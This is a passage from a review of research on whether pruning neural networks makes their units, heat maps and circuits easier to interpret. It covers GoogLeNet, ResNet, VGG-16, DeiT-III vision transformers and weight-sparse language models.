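von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used the MIS, the automatic score for how easily people could match a unit's photographs to its examples. They pruned GoogLeNet by removing single weights, whole kernels or input channels, with and without retraining. The correlation between the pruning rate and the MIS was 0.092. Pruning rate therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the score.

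This agrees with the ResNet-50 result, but a correlation detects only a steady rise or fall, so a moderate level of pruning could still help. For example, if a network scored 0.80 unpruned, 0.90 with 40% of its weights removed and 0.80 with 80% removed, the correlation would be zero even though the score peaked at 40%.

Von Rad and Seuffert found that networks pruned without retraining could still get high scores when their accuracy was as low as 0.1%, which is no better than guessing on ImageNet. They suggest that the units of such a network might mainly distinguish colours, which would let people predict the units' responses well even though the network couldn't recognise anything. The MIS gave a similar result for the ResNet-50 with random weights. An unchanged score after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the units still detect anything useful.

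Units in the last layer consistently had low scores, which is also odd. Each of these units stands for one class, so its example photographs and test photographs should mostly show that class and be easy to match. In the three pruned networks that von Rad and Seuffert checked, a class's accuracy was almost unrelated to its unit's score. One possible reason for the low scores is that photographs of the same class can look very different from each other, which lowers any score based on visual similarity.

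Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Sparse Networks from Scratch*, measured how strongly each channel favours one class. Let $a_{k,c}$ be the total magnitude of channel $k$'s responses to all the training pictures of class $c$. The channel's class specialisation is

$$s_k=\max_c \frac{a_{k,c}}{\sum_{c'} a_{k,c'}}.$$

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a channel that is equally active for every class has a specialisation of 0.1. A channel with half its total response on frog images has a specialisation of at least 0.5.

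Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found less specialisation in sparse networks than in dense ones for all three architectures they tested. The statistical evidence was strong for a VGG-16 and a wide residual network, and weaker for an AlexNet. The gap grew with depth. They suggest that sparse networks match the accuracy of dense ones by learning more general features, each useful for several classes.

These networks were sparse from the start of training, so the result isn't directly about pruning a trained network. The training method regularly deleted small weights and added new connections elsewhere. In a later version of the paper, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer moved this analysis to an appendix and no longer counted it among their main results.

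Lower specialisation also doesn't mean that a unit is harder to interpret. A clean vertical-edge detector could respond equally to all ten classes and have the lowest possible specialisation, while a unit that responds to a confusing mixture of frog skin and green background could have high specialisation. The result is more informative about late layers, where people often hope to find a unit for each object.

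### Separating pruning from retraining

Zhang compared pruned vision transformers with a fine-tuned but unpruned control to measure how much retraining alone changes the units. The main model was DeiT-III, trained on ImageNet. The main pruning method, Wanda, removes the weights with the smallest product of their magnitude and the size of their input.

For each of 100 classes, Zhang scored the 50 units in the last block that mattered most for that class on discriminability and label entropy. Discriminability is the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a picture of the class than to a picture of something else, or less strongly if the unit suppresses the class. It ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). Label entropy measures how widely a unit's strongest responses spread over the classes. An entropy of $H$ corresponds to an even spread over $e^H$ classes.

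| Network | Discriminability | Label entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.853 | 3.23 | 25 |
| Dense, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 3.40 | 30 |
| 70% of weights removed, fine-tuned | 0.791 | 3.39 | 30 |
| 90% of weights removed, fine-tuned | 0.774 | 3.80 | 45 |

Fine-tuning alone (second row) lowered discriminability more than fine-tuning and pruning together (third row), so at 70% sparsity pruning seems to have partly reversed the loss. Without this control, a comparison of the first and third rows would suggest that pruning made the units less selective. At 90% sparsity, the units did respond to more classes than the control units, but by then accuracy had fallen by about 20 percentage points.

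In 10 of 14 comparisons across the measures of units, features and heat maps, fine-tuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70%. The direction of the pruning effect also varied. In DeiT-B, a second vision transformer, pruning made the units less discriminative than those of the fine-tuned control.

Retraining may therefore also explain some of the turnover of labels in ResNet-50, which had no such control. It is less likely to explain why the counts stayed level, because it would have had to cancel an effect of pruning in all three networks and at every sparsity up to the turning point.

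### Heat maps of the network's decisions

Other studies of pruning use attribution maps, which are heat maps of how much each part of a photograph contributed to a decision. Grad-CAM, the most common method in these studies, adds up the channels of a late layer:

$$\text{map}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to channel $A_k$. The map explains one decision about one photograph, not what a kernel detects. If pruning left every channel unchanged but altered the later weights, the values of $\alpha_k$ would change and so would the map, while the kernels' maximising images stayed the same. Attribution maps are therefore only indirect evidence about kernels.

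A pruned network's heat maps can get worse simply because the network has become less accurate. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, pruned a network that classifies birds. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the bird before pruning, but also highlighted the background when 23% of the weights were left. The attributes that best predicted each species changed too. For the house sparrow, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill replaced black upperparts and brown as the primary colour, while a grey breast remained. But accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48% by the time about 28% of the weights remained. A network that has lost this much accuracy probably has worse explanations whatever caused the loss, so these results don't show how pruning affects explanations when accuracy stays the same.

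Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, kept accuracy higher and asked people to judge the maps. They pruned the convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on ten ImageNet classes, and collected 37,500 answers from online workers over three experiments. In the last one, participants saw only the 10% of a photograph that Grad-CAM marked as most important, and had to name the class:

| Convolutional weights left | Correct | "Don't know" or "none of the above" |
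|---|---|---|
| All | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.4% | 9.0% |
| 1/4 | 82.1% | 12.6% |
| 1/8 | 81.2% | 13.4% |
| 1/32 | 81.3% | 14.2% |

Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning, which removes half the weights, is a "sweet spot" where the network's accuracy and people's understanding both improve. But people's answers improved by only 0.6 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce with 2,500 answers for each network. The fall of about four points with heavier pruning is more convincing.

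In the other experiments, participants rated which of two heat maps seemed more reasonable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average preference between any two networks was less than 0.03, and participants hardly agreed with each other. The network with an eighth of its weights remaining scored best, although its maps led to the fewest correct answers in the naming task.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, replaced the participants with outlines of the objects in each photograph. One of their scores is the share of a heat map's total intensity that falls inside the outline, so a map with 60% of its intensity on the dog scores 0.6. The other takes as many of the map's highest-ranked pixels as the object has, and counts the share that lie inside it. The favourable levels depended on the architecture:

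| Network | Sparsity at which accuracy and map scores both improved |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 50%, but one score got worse |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | None |

Cassano and colleagues tested many levels of sparsity with several kinds of map and two scores, so some levels would probably look favourable by chance. Repeating the pruning with different random seeds would show whether the same levels score well again. The scores also assume that a good map highlights the object. If a network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, an accurate map should include the water, but it would score worse than one that wrongly left it out.

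A different test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and checks how quickly the network fails. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) used it in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* on a pruned ResNet-18 trained on the same ten classes that Merkle and colleagues used. They interpret faster failure as a sign that the maps identify the important pixels more accurately. Relative to the unpruned network, the pruned one failed fastest with about 20% of its weights removed for maps made from simple gradients, and with 50–70% removed for another kind of map.

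Zhang's pruned vision transformers also lost confidence faster when pixels were removed in random order, so part of the apparent gain came from greater sensitivity to missing pixels. The advantage of the map's order over a random order was 0.18 for the dense network, 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. The ResNet-18 results may have the same explanation, so they need the same comparison with random order before they can count as evidence of better maps.

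Suwal and colleagues also looked for concepts inside the network, which is closer to studying kernels. They cut patches from photographs that the network classified as "parachute" and separated the patches' activations into ten recurring patterns, each a combination of units. In the unpruned network, the most important pattern showed brightly coloured canopies against the sky. The patterns changed little when 10–20% of the weights were removed. From 30% onwards, they increasingly mixed parachutes with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. Accuracy at 70% was 84.0%, compared with 84.2% for the unpruned network.

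This is the clearest sign that pruning can harm interpretability before it harms accuracy, but it comes from one class that the researchers judged by eye. Parachutes may also be unusual. In Merkle and colleagues' naming task, correct answers fell from 88% to 71% for parachutes but rose from 90% to 96% for dogs when a quarter of the weights remained. Testing several classes with people who didn't know which network they were judging would give a much firmer result.

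### Why sparsity might help

A small network that classifies handwritten digits shows why people expect sparse networks to be easier to understand. It has 26,432 weights and two hidden layers of 32 units each. Iterative magnitude pruning can reduce it to 539 weights, and it still classifies 90.5% of test digits correctly. Researchers can then draw its entire calculation as a graph, with a node for each operation and a line for each number passed between operations.

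The first drawing of the network was still hard to follow, with 963 nodes and 1,173 lines. Leaving the first layer unpruned made the drawing much simpler, even though the network then kept 95% of its weights, so the number of weights was a poor guide to how readable the network was. The first layer's weights can be printed as pictures instead of lines, which let pruning concentrate on the later layers. The new drawing shows that ink in the middle of the input image counts against the digit 0.

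The approach worked badly for a convolutional network. With only 187 weights left, accuracy had fallen to 80%, and the graph for a single digit's score still had 1,659 nodes. A kernel applies each of its weights at every position, so one surviving weight can add hundreds of lines to the graph. Sparse kernels can still be easier to read individually, but the calculation for a whole image remains large.

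Training a network to be sparse has produced much better evidence. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

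The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Keeping only the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and removing them severely reduced it.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a small diagram alone.

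*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained on their own, which is far less common in dense models.

For a fixed total number of weights, however, making the model sparser made its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They limited the share of units that could be active at once to about one in four, so the sparse weights may not be responsible for the whole improvement.

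### Modular weights without smaller circuits

Zhang tested whether ordinary pruning gives vision transformers the same advantage. Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that the units fell more clearly into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The gap in modularity between the network and copies with shuffled weights was 0.27 for the dense network, 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Fine-tuning alone left the gap at 0.27.

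Most of this extra structure lay in the positions of the weights that pruning had removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

The circuits behind the network's decisions didn't shrink. For each class, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, such as single hidden units, that could reproduce whether the network chose that class while all other nodes were held at their average activation. A less accurate circuit can be smaller, so Zhang compared circuits that reproduced the network's decisions equally accurately.

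| Network | Nodes in an average class circuit | Share of the remaining weights that the circuit uses |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% of weights removed, fine-tuned | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% of weights removed, fine-tuned | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The pruned circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense ones. This is weak evidence of simplification, because pruning removed weights throughout the network and the circuits used at least as large a share of those that remained. Circuits for different classes also didn't become more separate. Some of the small growth in nodes also occurred in the control. In a separate comparison at 70% sparsity, fine-tuning alone added 0.24 percentage points and pruning added another 0.58.

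The circuits found by the search contain much of what the network depends on to identify each class. Zhang tested this by removing 70% of a network's weights without retraining, then restoring some of them. Restoring the weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to the classes overall. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%.

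The measured size of circuits in pruned networks depends on the method. When Zhang let the network's normalisation steps amplify the remaining nodes, these circuits could appear smaller than those in dense networks. Zhang's study covers only two vision transformers and no convolutional networks.

### How the findings fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because some measures assess single units, some assess weights and others assess the circuit behind a decision. In a kernel with 576 weights, for example, 100 might produce nearly all of its response to photographs. Pruning the other 476 hardly changes that response, so network dissection gives the kernel the same label as before and its MIS stays about the same. Someone who reads its weights has far fewer to consider. But if the network relied on this kernel to recognise a class before pruning, it still does, so the circuit for that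 class has as many kernels as before.

This would account for the results on ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and DeiT-III, but not for the parachute patterns, which deteriorated at a sparsity where the ResNet-50 counts were still steady. The two measures may disagree because network dissection uses only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses, so a unit can keep its label while its weaker responses become more mixed. The parachute patterns combine many units and may be more sensitive to such changes. The networks had also learned different numbers of classes, 1,000 in one case and ten in the other.

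The effect on interpretability also depends on how much is pruned. Most of the reported benefits for heat maps are small and occur when at least half the weights remain. Heavier pruning causes most of the reported harm, which often accompanies a loss of accuracy. A study that tests only one pruning level, or fits one trend across all levels, could miss either effect.

The largest difference is between the language models, which had small circuits, and the vision transformers, whose circuits were unchanged. How each network became sparse may explain it. Zhang hypothesises that training under a sparsity limit can organise the calculation around few connections, whereas pruning deletes weights from a calculation that dense training has already organised. Rewinding falls between the two, because the surviving weights are retrained from an early point in training without the deleted ones. It didn't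 increase the number of interpretable units in ResNet-50.

The number of units may be just as important. Gao and colleagues made sparse models wider without adding non-zero weights, and the wider models had smaller circuits for the same quality of prediction. Extra units give a network room to represent features separately instead of mixing several in one unit. Pruning doesn't add units, and pruning whole kernels removes some.

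The sparse convolutional networks of Dettmers and Zettlemoyer are a partial test of these explanations, since they too trained with few weights from the start. Their channels became less specific to single classes. But where the analysis reports a figure, the networks kept between 5% and 50% of their weights, far more than one in a thousand, and nobody looked for circuits in them. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. The equivalent experiment for convolutional kernels would train one architecture both ways, add a retrained dense control, and apply the same measures of units and circuits to all the networks.
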